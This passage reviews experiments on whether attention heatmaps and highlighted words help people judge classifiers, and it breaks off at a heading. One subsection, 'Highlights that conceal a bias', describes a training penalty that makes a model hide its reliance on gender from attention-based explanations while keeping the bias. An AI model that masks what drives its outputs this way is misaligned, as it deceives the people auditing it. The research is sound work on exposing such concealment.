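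Few studies have tested people with heatmaps from vision transformers, and most of them are small. Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) come closest to testing attention maps in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*. They trained a vision transformer to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Their heatmaps combine attention weights with gradients across the layers, much like Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method. Three radiologists read 160 X-rays, first with only the model's prediction and then with a heatmap as well.

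The radiologists detected 64% of the collapsed lungs with the attention-based maps, compared with 61% before they saw the maps. The difference is three readings out of 135, and could come from looking at the same X-ray a second time. Grad-CAM maps from the same transformer made no difference. The radiologists rated 47% of the attention-based maps useful and 39% of the Grad-CAM maps. When the model had correctly found a collapsed lung, the two methods scored about the same (52% and 51%). The ratings are hard to interpret because most of the gap came from the model's wrong predictions, where a map might seem useful for exposing the error or for making it look convincing.

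Wollek and colleagues also included ten artificial maps made from experts' outlines of the pneumothorax. When the model had correctly found a pneumothorax, the radiologists rated these maps useful only 63% of the time. Experts who can already see the problem evidently don't always find a heatmap useful, even when it is in exactly the right place.

Other medical studies leave similar doubts. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM, and that they read about 25% faster. But they too read every scan without the heatmap first, so they already knew the scans when they read them with it. Morrison and colleagues describe an earlier study in which four medical experts assessed a new kind of map for transformers on images of the retina. Grad-CAM was about as good as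 the new map on one set of images and significantly worse on another.

The most recent comparison is *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, November 2026), a pilot study in which 33 people did both HIVE tasks with photographs of birds. Each person saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and explanations from three vision transformers that classify birds by their parts. PDiscoFormer colours the parts by how strongly they support the prediction. ProtoViT matches small regions to training photographs. IsoPartFormer, the researchers' own model, matches whole parts and shows each part's contribution as a percentage.

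The table gives percentages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct predictions that people accepted and the share of incorrect ones they rejected, so guessing would give 50.

| Explanation | Balanced accuracy in judging the prediction | True class picked from four | Model's choice picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.6 | 40.4 | 38.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 50.8 | 25.3 | 33.3 |
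| ProtoViT | 54.7 | 39.4 | 46.5 |
| IsoPartFormer | 53.4 | 43.4 | 51.5 |

Only Grad-CAM clearly helped people judge whether a prediction was right. They rejected 57% of the wrong predictions with it, compared with 33% in HIVE's test of Grad-CAM on birds. Each person judged only three pictures per method in each task, so the difference between the two studies may be partly chance. PDiscoFormer's coloured parts, which look most like an attention map, did not help. People accepted 77.6% of its right predictions and 76.0% of its wrong ones.

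IsoPartFormer's result matters because its explanations are unusually faithful. It calculates each part's contribution from that part's pixels alone, while the other part-based models also use information from the rest of the picture. When Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part, it kept 75% to 95% of its original contribution in the existing models and 3% in IsoPartFormer. People using IsoPartFormer were the best at identifying the model's choice, but hardly better than chance at judging whether a prediction was right. If a larger study confirms this, faithful explanations help people identify what a model chose but don't help them catch its mistakes.

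ProtoViT's results also differ from its earlier ratings. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024), ten college students felt they understood its reasoning better than that of two older prototype models. The pilot suggests they would still have struggled to use its explanations. Researchers still rely on such ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification, but did not have to predict or correct anything.

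### When knowing the location is enough

Where heatmaps clearly helped, people could tell what they needed to know from the location of the highlighting alone. In the photographs of huskies and wolves, the network could use either the animal or the background, which are in different places. People only had to see that the highlighted area was not the dog, without identifying any subtle property of it. They also saw the pattern repeat across pictures, which makes it harder to dismiss the highlighting on the snow as imprecision.

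The radiologists in Wollek and colleagues' study noticed a similar bias. In some X-rays, the maps highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that relies on the tube will do well on patients already being treated but may miss those who still need a diagnosis. The radiologists said afterwards that the maps had helped them recognise this weakness, although their own diagnoses had barely improved. This fits Müller's distinction, since they had learned more about the AI than about the patients' lungs.

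The leaf images also suited heatmaps, but for a different reason. The network was using real differences between two plant families that lay people would not have known to look for, but could see once a heatmap drew their attention to the right part of the leaf. Müller also found this in two studies that used heatmaps to teach people to tell similar categories apart, where learners who had seen the maps during training were more accurate in a later test. In an ordinary photograph of a dog, by contrast, people already know where to look, so a heatmap adds little.

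With the foxes, the heatmaps showed people which parts of the image the network relied on but not what it had detected there, and both species have similar ears and snouts in the same places. Colin and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar they looked, the less the heatmaps helped, and the foxes' regions looked very similar with every method. Faithfulness, measured by deleting the highlighted pixels, did not predict usefulness, and the most faithful methods were among the least useful on the two tasks where heatmaps helped. With only three tasks, the link between similarity and usefulness could reflect some other difference between the tasks, but it agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' results for dog breeds.

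Whether heatmaps help people judge a model also depends on what is wrong with it. Müller describes an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues (2022) in which people decided whether to recommend models, some of which had hidden faults. Heatmaps helped when the model had learned to rely on something irrelevant in the picture. They did not help when it had learned from wrong labels, when some of its weights had been reset, or when the pictures were unlike those it was trained on. Those faults have no particular location in a photograph, and people mostly ignored the heatmaps and judged by the labels the model gave.

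Even when a heatmap reveals a bias, people may not draw the right conclusion. In an earlier experiment by the same group, participants became less willing to recommend a biased model but did not fully reject it. Balayn and colleagues (2022), whom Müller also cites, watched developers use heatmaps to look for faults and found that some stopped once a few examples had confirmed their first suspicion. A developer who finds snow highlighted in five photographs of wolves still needs to check how many other photographs are affected and whether the network has other faults.

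## Experiments with highlighted words

Highlighted text should be easier to learn from than a heatmap, because people can read the words the model supposedly used. Only a few experiments have tested this with attention weights. Many more have used other importance scores. Their results show how people respond to highlighted words in general, but not how much attention weights help.

### Labelling texts with attention highlights

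In *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023) asked 100 employees of a data science consulting firm to sort short texts into two classes. Fifty judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, 25 decided whether a text was about a horror film or a comedy, and 25 chose between action and drama. Each person labelled 100 texts without seeing the model's answer. Some words were shaded blue, and the method used to shade them varied at random from text to text.

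One of the four methods, CLS-A, averages the classification token's attention weights for each word over the heads in the last layer of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. LIME removes words at random, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and the fourth method shades words at random. The table gives the average time per text and the percentage of correct labels.

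| Shading | Positive or negative | Horror or comedy | Action or drama |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS-A (attention) | 10.52 s, 96.1% | 9.13 s, 80.9% | 10.85 s, 85.9% |
| LIME | 10.83 s, 96.4% | 8.72 s, 79.1% | 11.25 s, 84.9% |
| SHAP | 10.74 s, 95.4% | 8.74 s, 80.4% | 11.66 s, 80.0% |
| Random | 11.21 s, 95.2% | 8.79 s, 79.9% | 12.28 s, 83.0% |

People were 6% faster with attention highlights than with random ones on the reviews and 12% faster on action and drama, and both differences were statistically significant. On horror and comedy they were slightly slower. Their accuracy was one to three points higher than with random highlights, but the significance tests cover only the times. Attention did about as well as LIME and SHAP, and it takes less computation because the model computes the weights anyway.

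The paper is inconsistent about the group sizes and the genre tasks. It gives the group sizes as 100, 50 and 50 in one place. It also swaps the two genre tasks in a later analysis, so the last two columns of the table may be the wrong way round.

A bigger problem is that nobody labelled text without highlights. Random shading draws the eye to irrelevant words and may slow people down. If people needed 10.5 seconds for an unmarked review, attention highlights would have saved them no time. The experiment also used only texts that the model had classified correctly, so words that supported the model's label also supported the right answer. It can't show what happens when the highlights support a wrong label.

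People also labelled texts faster when the model was more confident, and Bhan and colleagues conclude that explanations are better for confident predictions. But their analysis pooled all four kinds of shading, including the random one. A review with an obvious verdict is easy for both the model and the reader to label, which would produce the same pattern regardless of the highlights.

### How helpful people find the highlights

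The medical experts in Carvallo and colleagues' study had a low opinion of attention highlights. Five experts each sorted 200 research articles by type, such as randomised trial or systematic review, on Epistemonikos, a platform that many doctors use to find medical evidence. They saw the model's label and its probability next to the abstract, which was either plain or showed the attention weights as background colour, darkness of the letters or a bar under each word. After every article, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the highlighted words and the probability were.

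The average ratings for the highlighted words ranged from 1.57, for bars, to 2.58, for background colour on systematic reviews. The average rating for the probability was above 4 for every type of article and every display. This may partly reflect how well the model performed. It had an F1 score of 0.97 on this task, so an expert who saw a confident label had little reason to look for the words behind it.

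Background colour was more popular than bars, although Schuff and colleagues had found that bars almost remove the tendency to overrate long words. On a workload questionnaire with scales up to 100, frustration averaged 49.4 with bars and 30.3 with background colour, and mental demand averaged 48.5 with bars and 37.2 with background colour. The two studies are compatible because Schuff and colleagues measured how people read the scores, and an expert who only wants to find the phrase that reveals the study type doesn't need to read them precisely.

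Plain text caused the least frustration (27.8), and the experts felt they performed best with it, perhaps because they were used to it. All these results are tentative because there were only five experts and their answers varied widely. The study also reports how helpful the experts found the highlights, but not whether they worked faster or more accurately with them.

Low ratings can also mean that the weights pick out unhelpful parts of the text. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) compared two versions of a convolutional network that classified film reviews. Both gave each sentence an attention weight and highlighted the three with the highest weights. One learned these weights only from the reviews' labels, while the other also learned from sentences that people had marked as reasons for the label, about eight in a typical review of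 32 sentences.

Online workers saw 166 reviews that both versions had classified correctly and chose which highlights better supported each label. They preferred the highlights from the version trained on people's reasons in 43% of comparisons and those from the attention version in 20%, with the rest tied. When they compared the attention version's highlights with three random sentences, they preferred the highlights in 57% of comparisons and the random sentences in 16%.

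In one positive review, the two sentences with the most attention described the film's plot and setting, while the other version began with "the performances are absolutely breathtaking". A reader who already knows the label will find the other version more convincing, so the comparison measures how plausible the highlighting seems rather than how useful it is.

A more plausible sentence might even be less useful when the model is wrong. On reviews that both versions misclassified, Strout and colleagues noticed that the version trained on people's reasons tended to highlight sentences supporting the wrong label. The attention version more often highlighted sentences supporting the correct label, which could have alerted a reader to the mistake. They had too few such reviews to be sure, but Ray and colleagues' human-looking attention maps had a similar weakness, because they were convincing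 whether or not the model was right.

### Highlights that conceal a bias

If a model gives a high weight to "she" when it predicts someone's occupation, people can easily see a sign of gender bias. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that a developer can remove this sign and keep the bias. They trained models to classify short biographies as those of surgeons or other physicians. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers increased the imbalance by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and a tenth of the male non-surgeons. A recurrent network reached 96.4% accuracy with the full text and 93.3% without the words that revealed gender.

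To hide the bias, they added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$R=-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{i\in G}\alpha_i\Big)$$

Here $G$ is the set of gender words, such as "she" and "Mr", $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight on word $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is $0.69\lambda$ if the gender words receive half of the attention and $0.01\lambda$ if they receive 1%. The model can therefore reduce the penalty by moving its attention to other words, even if it still uses the person's gender.

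In the recurrent network, the share of attention on gender words fell from 50.3% to 0.08%. Accuracy stayed at 96.4%, so the network was almost certainly still using gender. The method also worked on BERT, where the share averaged over the heads fell from 13.9% to 0.01% with no loss of accuracy.

The network had already passed the information to other words, as with "waste" and "was" in the earlier example. In a related task, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on gender words to zero after training, and the network still identified people's gender correctly more than 99% of the time. A simpler model that could not pass information between words instead made the numbers representing the gender words larger, so that they still had an effect when multiplied by a tiny weight.

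Three graduate students then looked at 50 highlighted biographies from each of three versions of the recurrent network. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the original network's predictions and none of the penalized network's. They also rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. The original network's highlights scored 3.00, and the penalized network's deceptive highlights scored 2.67. The third network, trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, also seemed free of gender bias, but its highlights scored only 1.00 because they usually fell on a single uninformative word. The deceptive highlights were more believable because they still marked words like "medicine".

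Three people is a very small sample, although they agreed almost perfectly. It is also unclear how many individual predictions depended on gender, so the 66% cannot be checked. The students read the highlights well enough, drawing a sensible conclusion from false information that clear highlighting only made easier to believe. A better way to test for such a bias is to change "Ms." to "Mr.", along with the pronouns, and see whether the model's answer changes.

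### Following the model's answer

We can learn more about decisions from studies of other highlighting methods, because their participants usually also saw the model's answer. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones that other people were paid to write. People are very bad at this, but a simple linear model was right 87% of the time. The highlights marked the ten words with the largest weights in that model, with darker blue for larger weights. These weights are fixed numbers the model learned for each word, not attention weights. Each group had 80 workers, and each worker judged 20 reviews.

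| What workers saw with the review | Correct judgements (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 |
| Model's label | 61.9 |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7 |
| Label and highlighted words | 72.5 |
| Label and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6 |

Highlights without a label helped only slightly, partly because they didn't show whether a word suggested a genuine or a fake review. The workers had studied three reviews with the answers beforehand, and one worker said the fake one had the most "My's" and "I's". Lai and Tan suspect that the highlights might not have helped at all without such examples.

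When workers also saw the model's label, they gave the same answer as the model 78.7% of the time with real highlights and 73.4% with random ones. Even random highlights made them follow the model significantly more often than the label alone did. The real highlights carried some useful information, but part of their effect came just from looking like an explanation.

A short calculation suggests that the workers' accuracy came mostly from following the model, and not from knowing when to follow it. Suppose they followed right and wrong labels equally often. With only two possible answers, they would be correct whenever they followed a right label or rejected a wrong one:

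$$0.787\times 0.87+0.213\times 0.13\approx 0.712$$

This gives 71.2%, and the workers' actual score was 72.5%. They followed correct labels slightly more often than wrong ones, but the difference was not statistically significant with real highlights.

Following the model more often is a good strategy when the model is much more accurate than the person. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore tested people and a model that were about equally accurate. Online workers judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with help from a transformer that was right on 84% of them. Every group with help saw the model's label and confidence, and some groups also saw words that LIME had identified as important. Each group had about 100 people.

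On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate on their own, 89% with the model's label and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights. The last two figures do not differ significantly. Highlights made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. On book reviews, highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes on books were obvious to people, so they learned to rely on it less.

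The researchers also tried to stop people from following the model blindly. One display highlighted words for both labels in different colours, to show people the case against the model's answer. An adaptive display did this only when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with those low-confidence answers less often, but they were not significantly more accurate, because people who doubt the model still have to find the right answer themselves. Highlighting phrases chosen by a human expert, one of the researchers, did not significantly improve accuracy either. But for beer reviews, 70% of people found the help useful when the adaptive display used the expert's phrases, compared with 57% when they saw only the model's label and confidence.

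### Guessing an answer is easier than judging a model

Highlighted words can make a model's answer very clear to people. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) compared nine ways of choosing the important words or phrases in a text. None of the nine used attention weights, and two chose at random. Participants saw only the three most important words or phrases from a text and guessed its class. A guess that matched the model's answer scored 1 if the participant was confident and 0.5 if unsure. A guess that didn't match scored −1 or −0.5.

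On product reviews, LIME's words scored 0.69 on average and random words 0.06. Even on reviews that the model had misclassified, LIME scored 0.64. People usually guessed the model's wrong answer from the words alone, as some of Lu and colleagues' participants seemed to do. The words on these reviews help someone who wants to predict the model, but they mislead someone who wants to know whether the review is positive.

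People found it much harder to tell a good model from a poor one. In another task, they saw the same review with highlights from two models, one clearly more accurate, and had to choose the more reasonable model. No method helped significantly more than random highlights on product reviews. On scientific abstracts, students and graduates did somewhat better with two methods that highlighted short phrases, but only when both models had classified the abstract correctly. Participants also tended to prefer the model with more highlights.

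In a third task, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used predictions the model was unsure about. Participants saw the model's answer, its probability, and words for and against that answer, but not the text itself, and tried to name the true class. On product reviews, they scored about 0.5 when the model was right and about −0.5 when it was wrong, and the scores were similar when the words were chosen at random. Participants apparently went along with the model's answer most of the time.

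Highlights can still reveal a fault. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a study by Springer and Whittaker of a system that judged the emotional tone of users' writing. The highlights showed users that the system scored each word separately and ignored context, which disappointed them. But its scoring was fairly accurate, so users understood how it worked but may have trusted it too little. In a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people improved a text classifier by removing words that it should not have relied on. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether they needed the explanations to do this.

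### Highlights in answers from language models

More recent studies have tested highlights in text that a language model writes, and these highlights usually don't show importance scores. *HoT* (2025), for instance, tests prompting a model to mark the key facts in a question, and again where it uses them in its answer. The models in the paper, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024.

In one experiment, 63 students each checked ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions and decided whether the final answer was right. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the answers with highlights, and the others saw them without. With highlights, students needed 47 seconds per answer instead of 62. They recognised 84.5% of the right answers, up from 78.8%, but only 54.8% of the wrong ones, down from 72.2%.

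Whether this counts as an improvement depends on how often the model is right. If $p$ is the share of right answers, highlights change the students' overall accuracy, in percentage points, by

$$5.66\,p-17.38\,(1-p)$$

The highlights raise accuracy only when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. For a model that is right 95% of the time, they raise accuracy by about 4.5 points, but people miss 45% of its mistakes with the highlights and 28% without them. If people are checking the answers to catch mistakes, the highlights make the check worse. The exact figures are uncertain because the students varied a great deal.

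Highlights can also mark likely mistakes instead of supporting facts. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested such highlights with professional translators who corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. In the main task, 24 translators each worked with one of four displays: plain text, highlights from a model trained to find errors, highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty, or highlights where at least two of three earlier translators had made changes. The last kind shows roughly what a very good error detector could achieve.

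None of the displays made translators consistently faster, not even the highlights based on real corrections. Highlights had a significant effect on speed for Italian but hardly any for Dutch. Sarti and colleagues also compared the same translators with and without highlights. On medical texts, two-thirds were slower with highlights, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster. With only three translators per display in each language, individual differences in speed could easily hide a modest benefit.

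Marking doubtful passages also changes how much people trust the rest. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output made people less likely to rely on its mistakes, but also more likely to reject correct answers. It also cites a study in which highlights based on each statement's factual accuracy made answers easier to check and increased trust.

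People respond to written explanations much as they do to supporting highlights. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Unlike highlighted words, sources give people something outside the answer to check.

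### Speed, accuracy and trust

Highlighting most consistently affects how readily people accept the model's answer. Highlights that support the answer usually make people agree with it more, even when it is wrong, and highlights that mark doubtful parts make them more suspicious, even when it is right. The book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment are an exception, which suggests that people resist the effect when the model's mistakes are easy to see.

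Highlights often save time, but this depends on their quality and the task. Alqaraawi and colleagues mention a trivia game in which highlighting the words shared by a question and a proposed answer helped people decide faster whether to trust the answer. An earlier study cited in *HoT* found that good highlights speed up classification, while poor ones make people less accurate. However, the students who checked answers faster also missed more mistakes.

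There is much less evidence that highlights make decisions more accurate. Accuracy rises when the model is more accurate than the person and the highlights lead the person to follow it. When the two are about equally accurate, highlights have improved decisions little beyond simply stating the model's confidence. The experts in Carvallo and colleagues' study also preferred a simple statement of confidence.

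The experiments on agreement did not use attention weights, and Bhan and colleagues' participants never saw the model's answer, so it is still unknown how much attention highlights would increase agreement with a model's mistakes. Even random highlights made people follow a model more often, so attention highlights probably would too.

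## What can be concluded from comparing images with text

No published experiment appears to have tested, with other factors held constant, whether people understand attention weights better as shaded words than as a heatmap over an image. Studies of highlighted words and studies of heatmaps used different tasks, models and participants, so a larger benefit in one group of studies doesn't show that the medium caused it. A few studies covered both media, and two experiments that share an author used similar methods, but none supports a direct comparison.

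### Studies that cover both media

Some papers compare "visual" with "textual" explanations but use "textual" to mean something other than highlighted words. In *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), a visual question answering system pointed to part of the image and also wrote a sentence to justify its answer. People saw the image, the question and the correct answer, and guessed whether the system had been right. They guessed more accurately with explanations than without. But unlike shading, a written sentence can name the property that mattered, so the result doesn't apply to highlighted words.

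Other experiments show people both media at once. In a test described in *MultiViz* (2022), people predicted a model's output from displays of how much each kind of input had mattered. They saw these displays together, so the test can't show which one they understood. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for attention-based models that take several kinds of input, suggests that studies with people could compare explanations across media, though with some bias.

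In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) had ten participants outline the most important area in each of 100 photographs. Two electrical engineers and two physicians marked the words that revealed the topic of online posts about electronics or medicine. Mohseni and Ragan then compared the outlines with LIME explanations of an image classifier. About 39% of what LIME highlighted lay in the areas people had marked, and the highlights covered 58% of those areas. They did not score any explanations of text. The image scores measure plausibility, and text scores would have too, because participants never saw an explanation or predicted what a model would do.

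*Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021) is a larger version that matched the image and text conditions more closely. Ten online workers annotated each of 1,100 images and 400 texts, using similar tools for both. Another 200 people rated heatmaps of cats and dogs, but nobody rated highlighted text. The ratings correlated at only 0.43 with how well the heatmaps matched the areas people had marked. Raters minded less when a heatmap covered the background than when it missed part of the animal, much like the participants who preferred large highlights in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Readers might be less tolerant of extra highlighted words, but the study did not test this.

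### The same choice for photographs and tweets

*How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020) used the same procedure for images and text. Online workers saw an input, the model's label and two explanations, and chose the better one. The images were small photographs in ten categories, and the texts were tweets with a positive or negative tone. Convolutional networks classified both. The table shows how often people chose each type of explanation when it was one of the two options.

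| Explanation | Images (%) | Text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 47.7 | 70.4 |
| SHAP | 33.7 | 59.9 |
| Anchor | 38.9 | 25.8 |
| Gradient map | 39.4 | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8 | – |
| Similar training examples | 89.6 | 43.7 |

Each choice has one winner and one loser, so the image and text columns would each average 50% even if people had found all the explanations useless. The much higher scores of LIME and SHAP on text are therefore not evidence that they work better on text than on images.

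LIME also had different competitors in the two media. On images, it competed with similar photographs, which won about nine times in ten. If those photographs beat all five competitors equally often, LIME's success rate against the other four methods was

$$\frac{5\times 47.7-10.4}{4}\approx 57\%$$

On text, the similar examples were weaker competitors, because the nearest training tweets often seemed unrelated to the tweet in question.

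Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that LIME might really suit text better than images because words are already units of meaning. LIME has to divide an image into segments before it can score them, and the result depends on how it divides the image. This fits the argument that people can interpret a word more easily than a region. However, people's preferences don't show whether they could predict the models' outputs.

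### A meta-analysis with too few image studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) reports a large gap between text and tables of data. It combines experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice and an explanation. Compared with unaided people, they performed 0.72 standard deviations better on text and 0.01 better on tables.

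Only two of the nine articles used images, so Schemmer and colleagues drew no conclusion about images. Neither tested heatmaps. In one, people judged the fat content of meals using rules or examples, and in the other they identified dog breeds using the model's confidence.

The gain on text also includes the benefit of the models' advice, so people may have improved because the advice was good, whether or not they understood the explanations. When Schemmer and colleagues compared advice with and without explanations, across all kinds of data, the difference was 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30).

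### Highlighted words in book descriptions and film reviews

The closest matched pair of experiments rests on the idea that a good explanation lets people label things faster and more accurately. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, combined speed and accuracy in a measure called the information transfer rate:

$$\mathrm{ITR}=\frac{I(H;M)}{t},\qquad I(H;M)=\sum_{h,m}p(h,m)\log_2\frac{p(h,m)}{p(h)\,p(m)}$$

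Here $H$ is the person's label, $M$ is the model's label and $t$ is the average response time in seconds. $p(h,m)$ is the share of all items that the person labels $h$ and the model labels $m$. The mutual information $I(H;M)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing one label reduces uncertainty about the other.

Suppose two labels are equally common and the person's mismatches are evenly spread between them. The mutual information is 1 bit if the person always matches the model, 0.53 bits if they match 90% of the time, 0.28 bits at 80% and zero at 50%. A person who always gave the opposite label would also score 1 bit, because their label would perfectly predict the model's.

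Online workers sorted book descriptions into nine categories and labelled 1,024 film reviews as positive or negative. The model was a linear classifier that scored each word separately and ignored word order. Its F1 scores were 0.86 on books and 0.87 on reviews. Workers saw each text either plain or with three words highlighted in yellow, but never saw the model's label. The researchers selected the highlighted words with LIME in some texts and with COVAR in others. COVAR favours words that tend to appear in texts the model assigns to the predicted class.

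The table gives the rate at which people's labels matched the model's and the rate at which they matched the true labels.

| Task and display | Correct labels (%) | Seconds per text | Bits per second, model's labels | Bits per second, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, plain | 61.7 | 8.67 | 0.156 | 0.165 |
| Books, LIME | 64.5 | 8.10 | 0.179 | 0.187 |
| Books, COVAR | 65.9 | 8.12 | 0.189 | 0.197 |
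| Reviews, plain | 78.0 | 8.91 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Reviews, LIME | 81.7 | 7.18 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| Reviews, COVAR | 84.5 | 6.66 | 0.072 | 0.060 |

Highlights made people faster and more accurate on both tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. This is better evidence for highlighting than Bhan and colleagues' experiment with attention weights, because it included a comparison with plain text, while every text in their experiment had some shading. In a separate test on books, random highlights lowered the rate by 4.5%, so the choice of words mattered.

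With COVAR, people labelled about 34% more film reviews in the same time and produced about 45% more correct labels. Schmidt and Biessmann say that explanations more than doubled productivity, because the rate for true labels rose from 0.028 to 0.060. That rate rose more than the number of correct labels because it uses mutual information, which grows faster than accuracy. Going from 78% to 84.5% correct increased the information per review by about 60%.

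A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean people understood the model, either, since anyone who gets better at judging reviews will also match an accurate model more often.

When people labelled film reviews with COVAR highlights, their labels gave more information about the model's answers than about the true labels. Schmidt and Biessmann measure this with a trust coefficient, which is the rate of information about the model's labels divided by the rate for the true labels. It was 0.71 for plain reviews and 1.22 with COVAR, which suggests that the highlights led people into some of the model's mistakes. Response time cancels out of the coefficient because it is the same in both rates, although Schmidt and Biessmann say the coefficient reflects it.

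### Faces with most of the pixels hidden

In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) applied the same idea to images. They asked 62 online workers whether faces looked angry or happy, and workers could also answer "I don't know". Each face appeared in ten steps, with 5% of its pixels visible in the first and 60% in the last. The visible pixels were those that an explanation method had ranked as most important to a convolutional network. Each worker judged 300 of these partly hidden pictures.

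The three explanation methods were plain gradients, guided backpropagation (a modified gradient method) and layer-wise relevance propagation (which divides the network's output score among the pixels). With 6% of the pixels visible, people gave a label in only 663 of 1,860 judgements. With 60% visible, everyone identified the emotion correctly. Between those levels, people were most accurate with guided backpropagation and least accurate with plain gradients, and the gap was widest at around 15%. The most helpful method again had a drawback, because people also tended to repeat the network's mistakes more often with guided backpropagation.

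The network performed so poorly that these results are weak evidence of whether people understood it. It identified the emotion in about 59% of the 114 faces, while always answering "happy" would have been right for 61%. Guided backpropagation may have helped simply because it left a more recognisable face. Consistent with this, no method clearly gave the network higher accuracy than the others on the partly hidden pictures.

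Workers also appear to have seen the same ten faces with each method, so they could recognise a face from an earlier round. The random order kept this from favouring one method, but it probably made the differences between methods smaller.

The two experiments test different things. People in the text experiment could read the whole text with highlights added, while in the image experiment the explanation determined which parts of the image people could see. Nobody saw a whole face with a heatmap over it, and there were no randomly chosen pixels for comparison. Lu and colleagues' test, in which people saw only a few words of a review, is a closer match for the image experiment. Biessmann and Refiano also report accuracy and response times separately and give no information transfer rates, so the two experiments have no common measure.

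### Why the same measure can still mislead

Two hypothetical cases show why calculating the rate for the faces would not solve the problem. Both have two equally common labels, and people's answers match the model's 90% of the time, so each answer provides 0.53 bits of information.

In the text case, people need 10 seconds to read a review, and highlights reduce this to 5 seconds because they can skip to the important words. This doubles the rate from 0.053 to 0.106 bits per second. In the image case, people recognise an animal and click the answer within a second. They spend much of that second moving the mouse, which a heatmap can't shorten. If the heatmap saves a tenth of a second, the rate rises by 11%, from 0.53 to 0.59 bits per second.

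The relative gain is nine times as large for text, but the gain in bits per second is slightly larger for images (0.059 compared with 0.053), even though the heatmap saved only a tenth of a second and the highlights saved five seconds. A researcher could therefore conclude that either medium gained more, depending on how the gain is expressed. People did not get better at matching the model with either medium.

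### What else differs between the studies

Biessmann and Refiano point out that people process images much faster than text, so highlighting text can save time in a way that heatmaps over images cannot. But some of the time saved may come from reading less carefully. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Carton and colleagues in which people judged whether online comments were toxic. With highlights, people raised fewer false alarms but missed more toxic comments, perhaps because they ignored the words that were not highlighted. People whose highlights came from an attention model were 52.4% accurate, compared with 52.5% for people who saw only the model's label and 54.4% for unaided people.

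The difficulty of the task can change the result even within one medium. In Schmidt and Biessmann's experiment, COVAR raised the rate for the model's labels by 21% on books and by 260% on reviews. Both tasks used text, the same type of model and the same number of highlighted words, so a gap this large between an image study and a text study would not be good evidence that the medium mattered. The number of labels also affects the rate, because a correct answer can carry up to 3.17 bits with nine equally common labels but only 1 bit with two. Without highlights, people's rate was nearly eight times as high on books as on reviews, although they made more mistakes on books.

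The models differed in how easy they were to explain. Schmidt and Biessmann tested highlighted words with a linear classifier, which gives each word a fixed weight, so a highlighted word contributes to the answer by itself. In a transformer, the same highlight may reflect information from neighbouring words. The test conditions were therefore unusually favourable to highlighted words, while the network for faces was hardly better than guessing.

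The explanations also differed in how much of the text or image they marked. Three words are roughly 2% to 4% of a film review of 400 to 1,000 characters, whereas the visible part of the faces ranged from 5% to 60%. Using the same method for both would not remove this difference. LIME, for example, can mark three words or three image segments, but segments vary much more in size, and one might cover a dog's nose or half of a lawn.

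Finally, researchers measured different things. Experts in Carvallo and colleagues' study gave attention highlights low ratings, while participants in Bhan and colleagues' study worked faster with them, so even studies of text alone can leave opposite impressions. Ray and colleagues tested whether people could predict a model's mistakes, which is harder than judging a film review. Müller's review of heatmaps excluded text, so a comparable figure for text would have to come from studies with other tasks and criteria.

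### An experiment that would isolate the medium

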